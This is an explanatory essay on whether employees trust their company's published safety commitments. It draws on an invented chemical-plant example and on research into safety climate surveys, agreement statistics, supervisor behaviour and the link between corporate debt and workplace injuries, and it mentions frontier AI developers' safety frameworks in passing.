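# Do employees believe their company's safety commitments? How money, staffing and treatment shape their trust

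## What does it mean for staff to believe a safety commitment?

Companies in dangerous industries publish safety commitments, and in recent years companies that build artificial intelligence have done the same. A published safety commitment is any public promise about safety, such as a policy, a set of rules, or a pledge of money or people. Employees can read it like anyone else, but they also see the budget, the rota, the deadlines and what happens to colleagues who object. Psychologists have asked workers since at least 1980 how much safety matters where they work, while management scholars and sociologists have studied the related subjects of trust, hypocrisy and rules that exist mainly on paper.

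In an invented example, the owners of a chemical plant print "safety first" on the gate, the website and the annual report. When the price of the plant's product falls, management cuts the team that inspects pipes, valves and pressure vessels from twelve people to seven. The slogan and the delivery dates stay the same, but checks start to run late. Dana, one of the remaining inspectors, asks to stop a line because its relief valve is two months overdue for a check, and her supervisor tells her to wait until Friday's shipment has gone. Her colleague Tom writes to head office about the backlog and is moved to night shifts the following month.

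Management has cut safety resourcing, which is the money, staff, time, equipment and authority given to safety work. The inspectors work on process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and releases. Preventing personal injuries such as falls is a separate job, so the plant could lose five inspectors and still report very few injuries that year. Tom was speaking up, which means raising a concern with someone who could act on it, inside or outside the company. If management moved him because of his letter, that was retaliation, which includes lesser punishments as well as dismissal.

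Does Dana still believe in "safety first"? It depends on which part of it she is being asked about.

### Three things an employee may doubt

Dana may doubt that the leaders mean their safety commitment. She may believe they mean it but doubt that seven inspectors can do the work of twelve. Or she may accept that they are sincere and have the means, but doubt that they will keep the promise once it becomes expensive. These doubts call for different remedies. A plant manager who sincerely wants safe valves but has too few inspectors needs a bigger budget, and another speech about values won't ease Dana's doubts. If the leaders never meant it, rehiring five inspectors will only partly resolve her doubts, because the supervisor can still overrule all twelve.

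The standard account of trust in organisations makes a similar division. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that it will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. They trace that willingness partly to how you perceive the other party's ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability means the skills and competence to have influence in a particular domain, so staff may trust a company's chemistry but not its maintenance. Integrity is the perception that the other party keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable, and matching words with actions contributes to it. Benevolence is a wish to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive. A perceived lack of any of the three can undermine trust.

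Doubt about the means is doubt about ability, if ability includes budgets and headcount as well as skill. Doubt about sincerity is mostly doubt about integrity. The worry about cost has no single counterpart in the model, and it is probably the most important of these doubts. When a leak would cost more than the repair, Dana can predict that the company will fix the valve. Mayer and colleagues do not call this trust, because people can cooperate with a party they distrust if its interests happen to match their own. They distinguish prediction from trust with the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger." Employees can predict his reaction, so nobody brings him bad news. Trust in the company matters when the repair costs more than the leak is likely to, because Dana then has only the company's principles and goodwill to rely on.

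The model was built to explain one person's trust in another, but there is some support for extending it to management. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, followed employees' trust in top management for 14 months and found that it rose after the firm brought in an appraisal system that staff found more acceptable. The new system raised trust by improving how employees saw management's ability, benevolence and integrity. The study was about appraisals rather than safety, but it suggests that employees judge management by the same qualities as they judge a colleague.

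The model also includes the employee's own general propensity to trust. This varies from person to person and most affects an employee's view when they know little about the other party. Two new inspectors could start at the plant on the same morning, read the same slogan and believe it to quite different degrees.

### Why staff look at the trade-offs

Staff can learn more about a company's priorities from its decisions than from its stated policies. *Theory in Practice* (Argyris and Schön, 1974) distinguishes espoused theory, which is how people think they behave, from theory-in-use, which is how they do behave. Safety researchers make a parallel distinction between espoused policy, which is what a company says its priorities are, and enacted policy, which is what its decisions and rewards show them to be.

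The psychologist Dov Zohar, whose work informs most of this field, holds that employees attend to the commitments a company enacts, which they infer from conflicts between goals. Workers want to know which behaviour will bring rewards and which will bring trouble. They can't learn this from a rule about valves alone, because there is also a rule about delivery dates. Zohar (2014) argues that employees learn which behaviour their bosses will reward from the priority of one demand relative to others, such as speed against accuracy. Safety is a good test because spending on it produces nothing to sell, so it competes with production speed and costs.

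In *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, Zohar and Luria (2005) describe how employees make sense of a mass of policies and practices, many of them contradictory, by looking for a pattern rather than relying on any single decision. If supervisors repeatedly ignore safety problems, or deal with them only when production allows, workers conclude that safety is a low priority and that working fast will be rewarded more than working safely. This happens as long as the practice is clear and stable. In an earlier study of army units, the same two researchers found that the share of conflicts in which a leader chose safety over the mission predicted how highly soldiers thought safety ranked, while the leader's consistency predicted how much the soldiers agreed with one another.

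So the cut from twelve inspectors to seven should not by itself decide whether the commitment is real, since management may have bought sensors that do the work of five people. The cut, the postponed valve and Tom's night shifts together are harder to reconcile with a real commitment. Trust can also rest on little evidence. Where safety and production have seldom conflicted, staff have seen few trade-offs, and they are trusting a promise that management has not yet had to keep at the expense of production.

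Head office writes the safety policy, but supervisors have some discretion in applying it, so two groups in one company can work under different policies in practice. Zohar and Luria found that company-wide perceptions were related to safe behaviour entirely through perceptions in the work group. They explain this by timing, because a supervisor's praise or criticism comes daily, whereas a pay review comes late and its outcome is uncertain. When Dana says that she doesn't believe the company, she may mostly be talking about her supervisor and his Friday shipment.

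### Climate, culture, integrity and decoupling

If most of the inspectors see things as Dana does, the plant has a poor safety climate. Safety climate is employees' shared perception of how much safety counts in practice, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. In *Safety Climate in Organizations*, a review of the field, Griffin and Curcuruto (2016) use the term only for perceptions shared by members of a group or company, not for one person's view. They also distinguish climate, which describes the workplace, from attitudes such as fatalism about accidents.

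Safety culture consists of the habits and assumptions about safety in an organisation, which change slowly and which people may not be able to put into words. Griffin and Curcuruto treat climate as the surface of culture, a snapshot at one moment. At the plant, the perception that "my supervisor puts shipments first" is part of the climate, while the assumption that good inspectors don't hold up a line is part of the culture, and a new hire might absorb it without anyone stating it. Payne, Bergman and colleagues, in *Safety Climate of Small-to-Medium Enterprises*, point out that studying culture calls for observation and interviews, and that much research with "safety culture" in its title has used questionnaires and measured climate instead.

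Believing a promise is slightly different from both of these, since a plant could have an excellent safety climate without publishing any commitment. Behavioural integrity does involve promises. Simons (2002), in *Behavioral Integrity*, defined it as the perceived pattern of alignment between a manager's words and deeds, especially the keeping of promises. The idea extends naturally to a company. It differs from integrity in the trust model because the words need not be admirable. Halbesleben, Leroy and colleagues (2013), in *Living Up to Safety Values in Health Care*, note that a leader who openly disregards safety and acts accordingly could score well on consistency, so they study behavioural integrity for safety only where the leader espouses high safety values. Words and deeds can also differ harmlessly, as when a supervisor who never mentions safety always stops the line for a hazard.

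Sociologists describe another kind of mismatch, called decoupling, in which an organisation adopts a formal policy but daily work goes on unaffected by it. The theory dates from the 1970s and starts from the fact that many organisations need the approval of governments, funders and the public as much as they need efficient production. The structures that win approval often get in the way of the work, so organisations keep the structures but run the work separately. Goals become vague, inspections become a formality, and staff solve practical problems informally. According to the theory, this can last without anyone lying, because people assume that everyone else is acting in good faith and because committed employees make things work behind the scenes, as the seven inspectors help keep the slogan credible by working weekends to make the backlog presentable.

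Decoupling can exist without anyone noticing it, whereas behavioural integrity is a perception and can be wrong. Dana might see a broken promise because management didn't tell her it had bought sensors, or she might miss one because the backlog is in a part of the plant she never visits.

### What companies promise, and who can check

How much Dana's view matters depends on the kind of commitment. Journalists and regulators can find evidence about some commitments, but for others almost all the evidence is inside the company. The table covers four kinds that come up repeatedly. The frontier AI developer in its third row is a company that builds the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its safety framework is its published set of rules on which tests and safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable.

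| Commitment | What outsiders can check | What staff are best placed to see |
|---|---|---|
| A plant's safety policy | The text, reported injuries, fines | Whether supervisors stop work when the policy requires it |
| A programme that a regulator approves, as in aviation or nuclear power | The approved terms and the regulator's published findings | What happens between inspections, and whether the paperwork matches the work |
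| A frontier AI developer's safety framework | The text, later changes to it, published test reports | How long the testers had, and whether a bad result could delay a launch |
| A pledge of resources, such as a share of staff or computing power | The figure promised, and the outcome if the company publishes its accounts for it | Whether the team received the people and equipment |

The pledge of resources is the most precise of the four, since anyone with the figures can compare the amount promised with the amount given. But outsiders can rarely do this, because companies seldom publish what each team gets. "Safety first" is so vague that outsiders and staff can all look at the evidence and still disagree about whether management has broken it.

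The promises also differ in whom they protect. Workers at a chemical plant are closest to the hazard, so caring about staff and caring about safety largely overlap. An AI developer's framework mainly protects the public, so its employees could find the company generous and kind to them and still doubt that it would delay a product to protect strangers.

### Belief as evidence and belief as a cause

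Employees see things that outsiders don't, so their beliefs are evidence about the company. Those beliefs also affect how safe the company is, because they change what employees do.

Staff belief is worth treating as evidence partly because the alternative, official injury figures, can miss many cases. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus and colleagues, 2010) cites a United States government audit which suggested that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or the loss of bonuses. Under-reporting is also worse where safety climate is poorer, according to research reviewed by Payne and colleagues. Official figures therefore understate injuries most at the companies whose staff have the lowest opinion of their safety.

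Some direct evidence also suggests that workers' perceptions reflect actual conditions. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Organizational Climate and Safety* (2011) describes Zohar's first study, which sampled 20 production workers in each of 20 Israeli factories and found that their perceptions agreed with safety inspectors' rankings of the factories. Both measures were opinions, though, and a tidy factory might impress workers and inspectors alike. Studies of building sites in Maryland and Finland partly address this concern, because workers' perceptions there matched objective features of the sites.

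Employees' belief is still imperfect evidence that a company means its safety commitment. It depends partly on how trusting each employee is, and it may rest on experience with one supervisor. If the sociologists are right that decoupled organisations, whose practices don't match their formal policies, rely on displays of confidence, then staff may say they believe because they are expected to. An employee who voices doubt at some risk to her job has less reason to pretend, although she may have a grievance or be mistaken.

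Halbesleben and colleagues describe two ways that belief in a safety commitment could affect nurses' behaviour. Nurses who see a head nurse act on what she says about safety conclude that she will reward following the rules, so they take fewer shortcuts. They also conclude that her concern is genuine, so they feel safe admitting mistakes to her. In three surveys of 658 nurses, six months apart, this match between a leader's words and actions, called behavioural integrity for safety, was associated with fewer and less severe injuries and fuller reporting of injuries.

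The two routes can conflict. Safety rules ask staff to follow a procedure and also to admit when they have broken it. *Behavioral integrity for safety, priority of safety, psychological safety, and patient safety* (Leroy, Dierynck and colleagues, 2012) calls this a double bind. Among the 54 nursing teams it studied, those that gave safety a higher priority reported fewer treatment errors, while those that found it easier to speak to the head nurse reported more. Teams gave safety a higher priority and found it easier to speak up where the head nurse did what she said. At Dana's plant, a jump in reported faults could mean that the valves are getting worse or that people have started to believe someone will fix them.

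Employees can be wrong about a safety commitment, and their belief can still affect how safe the plant is. Suppose management has bought the sensors but told no one. The inspectors wrongly conclude that safety no longer matters and stop reporting small faults because they see no point, so the plant becomes more dangerous. If they instead wrongly believe the slogan, they may follow every procedure carefully and still be unable to get to all the valves. Accidents also affect what employees believe. Payne and colleagues note that employees read them as signs of how much their company values safety, so safety climate tends to deteriorate as incidents accumulate. If Dana's doubts appear in a survey taken after a fire, the fire may have caused them.

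## How do researchers measure whether staff believe it?

Researchers usually start with a questionnaire to find out whether one employee's doubts are shared by others. Staff rate a few dozen statements about safety where they work. The researchers check that people in the same team roughly agree, then average the ratings by team and by plant. No single questionnaire has become standard. Griffin and Curcuruto note that earlier reviewers found more than fifty themes in safety climate questionnaires, so the same score on two surveys may mean quite different things.

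### The statements that workers rate

Zohar and Luria wrote 16 statements about top management and 16 about the worker's direct supervisor. Workers rate each from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). The statements about top management include that it corrects hazards quickly even when this is expensive, considers safety when it sets production speed, and gives safety staff the power they need. Those about the supervisor include that he or she refuses to ignore safety rules when work is late, and is strict about safety at the end of a shift, when everyone wants to go home. Many of the statements describe a conflict between safety and something else, such as cost or deadlines.

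Other items measure how much management talks about safety. Workers rate whether it holds safety-awareness events and provides plenty of safety information. Zohar and Luria had meant to distinguish declarations from actions, but the answers were so closely related (correlations between groups of items exceeded 0.80) that they combined everything into one score. Perhaps companies that talk about safety also act on it, or perhaps workers who like their management rate it highly on everything. Either way, posters and presentations raise a plant's score, which makes it a poor measure of whether staff believe them.

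The main alternative is the *Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire (NOSACQ-50)* (Kines, Lappalainen and colleagues, 2011), developed by researchers in the five Nordic countries. It has 50 statements, 22 about management and 28 about the work group. One is that management accepts risk-taking when the schedule is tight, and another is that management looks for causes rather than culprits after an accident. Statements about the group begin "We who work here" instead of "I" because workers are meant to report on the group rather than themselves. NFA (2026), the Danish work-environment research centre that helped develop the questionnaire, counts more than 950 studies that have used it, with over 140,000 respondents.

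Kines and colleagues ask about "managers and supervisors" together because they thought workers might struggle to tell the levels apart, and because separate questions would have doubled or tripled the number of items. This is sensible for a general assessment, but a low score can't show whether workers doubt their supervisor or head office. In Zohar and Luria's data, a team's rating of its supervisor and its plant's rating of top management correlated at only 0.41, so one is a poor substitute for the other.

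Simons's behavioural integrity scale measures this more directly. Employees rate whether their manager's actions match the manager's words, whether the manager practises what he or she preaches, and whether the manager keeps promises. The scale covers promises in general rather than promises about safety. In the six-item *Supervisor Behavioral Integrity for Safety Scale*, employees judge whether a supervisor's safety promises, instructions and practices are consistent, but this measures their view of the supervisor, not of the company.

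### Getting usable answers

Kines and colleagues tested their items on six people with no background in safety research. They gave them cards with one statement on each and asked them to match each statement to the theme it was meant to measure. The six got 52% right on average, and the researchers reworded, moved or deleted the worst items.

The researchers also changed the response scale. Their early versions offered five answers, with "neither agree nor disagree" in the middle. Replies showed that this answer didn't work as a midpoint for some items, and the researchers suspected that some workers were using it to mean "I don't know". So they tested a five-answer version on half of 139 construction workers and a four-answer version on the other half. Answers fell out of their expected order on 22 items in the five-answer version and three in the four-answer version, so the final questionnaire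 has four. The researchers concede that a worker with no opinion may now have to pick a side. A separate "don't know" box would avoid both problems.

Some respondents tick the same column for every statement. To catch them, Kines and colleagues mixed in negative statements, such as one that workers take no responsibility for each other's safety. Someone who strongly agrees with both that statement and its opposite probably isn't reading. They excluded 93 of the 753 construction workers in their first study for answering this way. Zohar and Luria left out negative statements because workers were reluctant to answer them. That reluctance may itself be informative, since giving a lukewarm rating to praise of your boss feels safer than agreeing with criticism.

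### Do people in a team agree?

A team's average counts as its climate only if the members give similar answers. The usual test compares the spread of their answers with the spread that random answers would produce:

r_wg = 1 − s²/σ²

Here s² is the variance of the team's answers, which grows as the answers spread out, and σ² is the variance expected if people answered at random. On a five-point scale with every answer equally likely, the average is 3 and the squared distances from it are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. Their mean is 2, so σ² = 2.

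Suppose five packers at Dana's plant rate the statement about correcting expensive hazards at 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. The average is 4, and the squared distances from it add up to 2. Dividing by four, one fewer than the number of people, gives s² = 0.5, and r_wg is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Researchers commonly require at least 0.70, so they would accept 4 as the packers' shared view.

If the packers' answers are 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, the variance is 1, the index falls to 0.5, and only one packer holds the average opinion of 3. With answers of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, the index drops to −1, because the team is more divided than it would be if its members answered at random. A low value means disagreement rather than distrust, since inspectors who all answered 1 would have the maximum index of 1. The packers might disagree because they work two shifts under different supervisors, or because their one supervisor is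 strict only on some days, but a researcher would have to investigate to find out.

A team can pass the index's threshold with less agreement than its score implies because, as Zohar and Luria point out, people tend to use only part of a scale. If nobody at the plant answers below 3, random answers would have a variance of about 0.67, and the packers' score would fall from 0.75 to 0.25.

There is a worse problem with long questionnaires. For a scale of J items, researchers usually calculate

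r_wg(j) = J·a / (J·a + 1 − a)

where a is the agreement on an average single item. This number climbs as items are added, even if agreement on each item stays the same. Zohar and Luria report a median of 0.80 for their 16 items about supervisors, which looks comfortable. But if they used the usual formula, a team reaches 0.80 when a is only 0.2, which means that its answers to a typical item are almost as scattered as random ones. *Managing creativity and compliance in the pursuit of patient safety*, a study of health-care staff, reports an average of 0.68 for three items on whether colleagues suffer for their mistakes. That is just under the threshold, yet on the same formula it corresponds to an a of about 0.41. So the scale that narrowly fails the test shows about twice as much agreement per question as the one that passes it. Zohar and Luria had their own doubts about the index and measured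 the strength of a climate by the plain standard deviation instead. Within teams it averaged 0.88 points, which is a lot on a five-point scale.

Researchers also check that teams differ from one another, because grouping answers by team is useful only if they do. In Zohar and Luria's study, differences between teams accounted for about 17% of the variation in workers' ratings of their supervisors. In the first Nordic study, differences between construction sites accounted for between 8% and 19% of the variation, depending on the theme. These differences are real, but most of the variation was among people on the same team or site.

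### What a study of 36 plants found

Zohar and Luria gave their two scales to 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 plants, which made metal goods, food, plastics and chemicals. Over the next three months, observers visited each group seven times at random moments with a checklist that included machine handling and protective equipment. On average, 66% of the behaviour they saw was safe. As a check, a senior safety inspector audited the plants separately, and his scores for behaviour had a correlation of 0.84 with the observers' scores.

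Zohar and Luria first looked at the company level alone and found that work groups behaved somewhat more safely in plants whose workers thought better of top management. These views explained about 5% of the variation in behaviour and 16% of the variation in how groups rated their supervisors. When the company and group levels were put into one model, it explained 19% of the variation in behaviour, and the company level no longer added anything detectable. These figures are the basis for the claim that company climate affects behaviour through the work group.

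Workers rated both levels in the same sitting, so the study can't show that opinion of the company came first. Each plant's management also had to agree to take part, in return for a workshop on the results, and companies with something to hide may well have declined.

The differences between teams are harder to dismiss. Within an average company, team scores for supervisors had a standard deviation of 0.60 points. Two fairly ordinary teams in one plant, one standard deviation either side of the overall average of 3.4, would therefore score 2.8 and 4.0 under the same published policy. Zohar and Luria also found that 84% of the teams that departed furthest from their company's climate were above it. They suggest that top managers tolerate a supervisor who is stricter than company policy more readily than one who is laxer. The 84% figure is a little hard to reconcile with the raw averages,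 which were lower for supervisors (3.37) than for top management (3.69), though the items on the two scales differ.

### What a company average can hide

Suppose Dana's plant employs 100 people. The seven inspectors rate management 1.5 on average and the other 93 rate it 4.0, so the plant's average is 3.8. A director who sees only that number will conclude that staff believe in "safety first", even though the people who know most about the valves don't. Researchers can avoid this by reporting results by team and looking most closely at the teams that work nearest the hazard.

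The mix of ranks among respondents can also distort the average. Surveys of hospital staff have repeatedly found that senior managers rate safety climate higher than nurses and other frontline workers. Managers aren't necessarily deceiving themselves, because they know about plans and budgets that staff haven't heard of. But they are also rating their own work, and they are seldom present when a supervisor lets someone skip a check. If managers average 4.2 and workers 3.2, raising managers' share of the sample from 10% to 30% lifts the overall score from 3.3 to 3.5, even if nobody's opinion changes. The Nordic samples varied about this much, with supervisors making up 11% of the first and people in leading positions 31% of the fourth. A company that wants to know whether staff believe its promise should publish the two groups' scores separately and treat a wide gap as a finding.

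### Interviews, observation and documents

Some researchers doubt that questionnaires can reveal the assumptions that matter most. Guldenmund (2010), in *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*, follows the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, who described culture as a core of basic assumptions surrounded by layers of professed values and visible habits. People take the core assumptions for granted, so asking about them directly is little use. Guldenmund therefore treats questionnaire answers as cautiously as official policy documents, because both record what people profess.

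In his alternative, the researcher watches people work, reads documents, and interviews staff alone and in groups. She then guesses what staff assume, predicts a situation in which that assumption would affect their behavior, and checks. At Dana's plant, she might guess that staff assume good inspectors don't hold up a line. If so, inspectors should postpone more checks in weeks with a large shipment, and she can check the maintenance log to see whether they do. She revises her guess and repeats the process until new material adds nothing.

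This would uncover a lot that a score of 3.8 doesn't show. It is also slow, and Guldenmund asks whether a different researcher in the same company would arrive at the same theory. He recommends working closely with the company, because managers are more willing to act on findings they helped to produce. But Dana may be less frank with a researcher she has seen having lunch with the plant manager. Interviewers who want to hear doubts about managers need to keep some visible distance from them.

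Researchers can use employee reviews on public websites, which the company doesn't control. Donald Sull and colleagues compared companies' official values with what employees write anonymously on Glassdoor, an employer review site. In this kind of comparison, software searches the reviews for passages about each stated value and sorts them into favourable and unfavourable ones. The method suits the subject well because it starts from the company's own published words and covers many companies at once.

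Employees choose whether to review their company online, so people who have just left in anger or whom the company has nudged to post something positive may be over-represented. Most reviewers also write more about pay and managers than about safety. Reviews that rarely mention safety are best treated as providing no evidence about it, rather than as a sign that staff are content. Text analysis of reviews is more useful for identifying a company that deserves a closer look than for determining whether its inspectors believe the safety policy.

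### Faults in the surveys, and some remedies

Dana has seen what happened to Tom, so she may not tell the truth on a form that her employer hands out. In Zohar and Luria's study, workers filled in the questionnaires anonymously during working hours, researchers collected them on the spot, and management could not find out who had taken part. Small teams are harder to protect, because "inspector, female, aged 50 to 59" may describe one person. Researchers can ask fewer personal questions and keep the raw answers away from the company. They can also withhold results for very small teams, but this may leave out the people with the most to say. For statistical reasons, Kines and colleagues calculated site averages only where they had at least eight responses, and the same rule at Dana's plant would exclude all seven inspectors. It would be better to pool their answers with those of inspectors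 from the company's other plants, or to have an outsider interview them.

Nonresponse can also skew the results, because employees who have given up on the company may not bother with its survey. A high response rate limits the damage. In Zohar and Luria's study 88% of workers took part, so even if the missing 12% would all have rated top management at 2, the average would have fallen only from about 3.7 to 3.5. With a response rate of 40%, the same assumption would bring it down to 2.7. Giving employees paid time to fill in the survey helps. So does comparing response rates between teams, since low participation in one team may be a sign of distrust. Researchers can also publish this kind of worst-case calculation next to the headline figure, which is as necessary in surveys of AI workers as in surveys of factories.

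When the same person reports both belief and behaviour, a survey can overstate the link between them. A cheerful worker may rate management highly and also claim to follow every rule, so the two answers will correlate even if belief has no effect on conduct. Kines and colleagues acknowledge that this probably inflated the links they found between climate and workers' own accounts of their behaviour. They averaged the answers by building site, which cancels out some individual moods, but a whole crew can still share an overly favourable view of itself. It is better to have someone else record the behaviour, as Zohar and Luria did with their observers. They found a correlation of 0.38 between a group's climate and its observed behaviour, which a worker's good mood cannot explain. Studies of whether belief predicts accidents likewise need accident data that don't come from the workers whose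 beliefs are being measured.

The most important problem here is that hardly any of these items mention the company's public promises, and better sampling won't fix that. A worker can answer all 32 of Zohar and Luria's items without having read the safety policy. Her answers will show how high she thinks safety ranks among her bosses' priorities, but not whether she believes a particular commitment. The integrity scales come closer because they cover promises, but only those made by a supervisor.

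A survey can quote the company's commitment and ask staff about it directly. If the owners of Dana's plant have promised to check every relief valve on time, staff can rate whether the owners mean it, whether the inspectors have the people and equipment to do it, and whether the owners would keep the promise if it delayed a large order. Dana might answer 4, 1 and 2, and management would learn far more from those separate scores than from their average of 2.3. Each question also needs a "don't know" option, and the survey should ask whether staff had seen the promise before.

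## How do budgets, staffing and working conditions change what staff believe?

Dana judges her company's commitment to safety more by the cut in inspectors and the postponed valve check than by its slogan. She is probably right to do so, though budgets are easy to misread.

### Why a costly decision counts for more than a statement

A safety statement costs almost nothing, so a company can make one whether or not it intends to act on it. Paying five inspectors or stopping production for a day is expensive. A company that cares little about safety will avoid those costs when it can, so employees who see a company accept them have some evidence that it cares.

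Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows how much they learn. Call a company committed if it really does rank safety above delivery dates. Then

odds after = odds before × P(act | committed) / P(act | uncommitted)

Here P(act | committed) is the chance that a committed company would do what Dana has just seen, and P(act | uncommitted) is the chance that an uncommitted one would.

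Suppose Dana initially thinks her company is as likely to be committed to safety as not. If 95 in 100 committed companies and 90 in 100 uncommitted ones put up safety posters, seeing the posters should raise her estimate from 50% to 51%. Suppose also that 60 in 100 committed companies would hold back a late order to check a valve overdue for inspection, but only 10 in 100 uncommitted ones would. If management holds back the order, her estimate should rise from 50% to 86%. If management ships it without the check, her estimate should fall from 50% to 31%, and a second such decision should lower it to about 16%.

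These numbers are invented, and staff don't actually do this arithmetic, but the example shows that cost matters only because it deters companies that aren't committed. If a regulator orders the valve check, committed and uncommitted companies will both do it, so Dana learns nothing about commitment, however expensive the check is. The same is true of sensors that management bought mainly to save on wages.

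Dana also has to know what the company gave up. If only the finance department sees the safety budget, a generous one won't reassure her until she notices the people or equipment it pays for.

### From a late shipment to a changed view of the policy

The plant manager has reasons for making Dana wait until Friday. Suppose the customer will deduct $30,000 if the order is late, and the manager puts the chance of a disastrous valve failure that week at 1 in 10,000 and its cost at $50 million. The expected loss from a failure is then $5,000, so waiting is cheaper, and a manager who cares about safety might choose it in good conscience.

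The manager hasn't accounted for what the inspectors will conclude. They see that the manager put a delivery date ahead of an overdue check, and on Monday they see another urgent order replace Friday's, but they never see the estimate of 1 in 10,000. The next inspector who finds an overdue valve doesn't ask to stop the line, because she expects the manager to refuse. The manager then gets fewer requests and may decide that the backlog has eased.

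The manager could have shipped the order and lost less of the inspectors' confidence by running the line at lower pressure until the check, or by booking the check for Monday and then refusing to move it. Either step would have reduced output somewhat, and the inspectors would have noticed.

In *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, Zohar and Polachek tested whether workers change their view when supervisors talk differently about such conflicts. They worked with 26 teams at a company that builds sections of large metal structures. Students phoned workers at random times of day and asked how much safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to matter to the supervisor in their last conversation. Half of the supervisors, chosen at random, then saw a bar chart of their own team's answers and set themselves targets. They did this in two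 sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, six weeks apart.

In teams whose supervisors got feedback, workers heard them give more importance to safety (up from 1.84 to 2.78 on a scale from 1 to 3) and less to speed (down from 2.27 to 1.41). Both scores hardly changed in the other teams. Safety climate, measured on a five-point scale, rose from 3.32 to 3.93 with feedback and from 3.19 to 3.29 without it. Two outside consultants who didn't know which supervisors had received feedback also audited the hazards. Their average score out of ten rose from 6.01 to 7.79 for the feedback teams and fell from 6.23 to 6.09 for the others.

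Because the researchers assigned supervisors at random, the gap is unlikely to come from happier or better-run teams getting the feedback. However, one supervisor close to retirement refused to take part, so his team moved to the comparison group. The published averages for teamwork messages include 0.77 on a scale that starts at 1, so that part of the data contains a mistake. The final questionnaires came only six to eight weeks after the feedback ended, which is too soon to know whether the change lasted.

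This result can still fit the idea that staff discount words, even though nobody increased a budget and the supervisors only talked differently, because they were talking about the job in hand. In Zohar and Polachek's contrast, one supervisor discusses output and then adds a general reminder to work safely, while another brings up the safety rule that applies to that day's production problem. A supervisor who pushes less for speed may also give up some output. Workers in the feedback teams reported a lighter workload afterwards (2.37 on a five-point scale, down from 2.75), so they may have been responding to an easier pace as well as to the conversations.

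The trial didn't test how workers would respond to decisions by head office, because before the audits the researchers removed any hazard that depended on action by senior managers. A supervisor can insist on goggles without anyone's approval, but would need approval to hire five inspectors.

### Workload, equipment and control over the job

Most research on working conditions compares what different workers report at a single point in time. Psychologists sort those conditions into job demands, such as physical effort and mental strain, and job resources, such as control over how to do the work. *Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011) pooled earlier research on how demands and resources relate to burnout, engagement and safety. The demand that explained the most variation in these outcomes differed by industry, but a supportive environment explained the most in every industry.

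He, Wang and Payne (2019), in *How is safety climate formed?*, pooled 136 studies to find which factors correlate with safety climate. The table shows some of their results for individual employees' perceptions, corrected for measurement error. A correlation of 1 means a perfect relationship and 0 means none.

| Factor | Correlation with perceived safety climate | Number of samples |
|---|---|---|
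| Quality of the relationship with the supervisor | 0.73 | 7 |
| General opinion of how the organisation is run | 0.58 | 22 |
| Leadership | 0.48 | 36 |
| Control over the job | 0.44 | 4 |
| Job resources overall | 0.35 | 10 |
| Job demands overall | −0.23 | 30 |
| Hazardous surroundings | −0.34 | 6 |

Workers who face heavier demands tend to think worse of safety where they work. He and colleagues expected this, reasoning that people who must meet strict deadlines no matter what will infer that safety isn't a priority. The link is modest, with a correlation of −0.23, so demands account for about 5% of the variation in perceptions. The correlation also ranges from roughly −0.49 to slightly above zero across settings, so in some workplaces busy people probably think no worse of safety than anyone else.

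The link is twice as strong in health care (−0.28) as elsewhere (−0.14). Nurses may see the effects of understaffing, such as a late dose or an unanswered bell, more easily than factory workers do, but this is only a guess. The health-care studies also found stronger links with leadership and with general opinion of the organisation, so the reason may have little to do with workload.

When He and colleagues put six features of the workplace into one analysis, job demands accounted for under 3% of what the six explained together, and leadership for 21%. Workload therefore adds little once you know what workers think of their leaders and their organisation. But this doesn't prove that staffing hardly matters, because leaders often decide the workload. If management cuts a team and the remaining workers think less of management as a result, this sort of analysis will attribute the effect to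 leadership even though it began with staffing.

None of the factors in the analysis measures safety budgets or staffing relative to workload. "Job resources" means things like control and autonomy, so we can learn little about money from the figure of 0.35. Payne and colleagues' list of the ways management shows its commitment is a little more relevant, because it includes safety training, rewards, equipment and housekeeping, which nearly always cost money. They also describe a survey of 30 small and medium-sized firms in India, in which lack of money was among the main obstacles to better safety practices.

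Physical conditions seem to affect what staff believe fairly directly. In a further analysis, He and colleagues tried to separate effects that ran through relationships at work from those that didn't. Leadership mattered only through relationships, but about four fifths of the effect of hazardous surroundings did not run through them. So a friendly supervisor may not make up for a floor that is always wet. For whole teams, the published correlation for hazardous surroundings is positive (0.32), while the one for individuals is negative, yet the paper reports no meaningful difference between the two levels. One of the signs is probably a misprint, and the team figure is based on only three samples, so it is best ignored.

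Most of these studies measured working conditions and safety climate at the same time, so they can't show whether overwork makes employees think less of the safety policy or losing faith in the policy makes them notice overwork more.

### Do companies short of money have more injuries?

If staff treat a tight budget as a warning, it matters whether tight budgets make work more dangerous. Researchers can seldom study safety spending directly because, as *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) points out, companies don't generally track it. Much of the spending goes on time rather than equipment, since a plant has to pay overtime or produce less when it trains workers or locks out a faulty machine until it is repaired.

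Cohn and Wardlaw instead matched the financial accounts of 2,251 listed American firms to government records of injuries at some 25,000 of their workplaces between 2002 and 2009. When a workplace had records for more than one year, they could compare it with itself over time, while allowing for changes that affected its whole industry or state. Constant hazards, such as handling molten metal, therefore can't explain the result on their own.

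When a parent company's debt as a share of its assets rose by one standard deviation (about 22 percentage points), the injury rate the following year was higher by 5.6% of its average. The figure was 6.5% for injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, and 7.7% for all injuries in industries that rely heavily on physical assets. Debt in the previous two years predicted injuries but debt in later years did not, which is evidence against injuries having caused the debt.

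This effect would be very hard to see from inside one plant. The average workplace in the data had 353 employees and an injury rate of about 4%, or some 15 injuries a year, so a 5.6% increase means less than one extra injury a year. Staff who say that safety has got worse since the company borrowed heavily may well be right, but they can't have learned it by counting injuries and would have to notice things like a missing training day or a worn cable.

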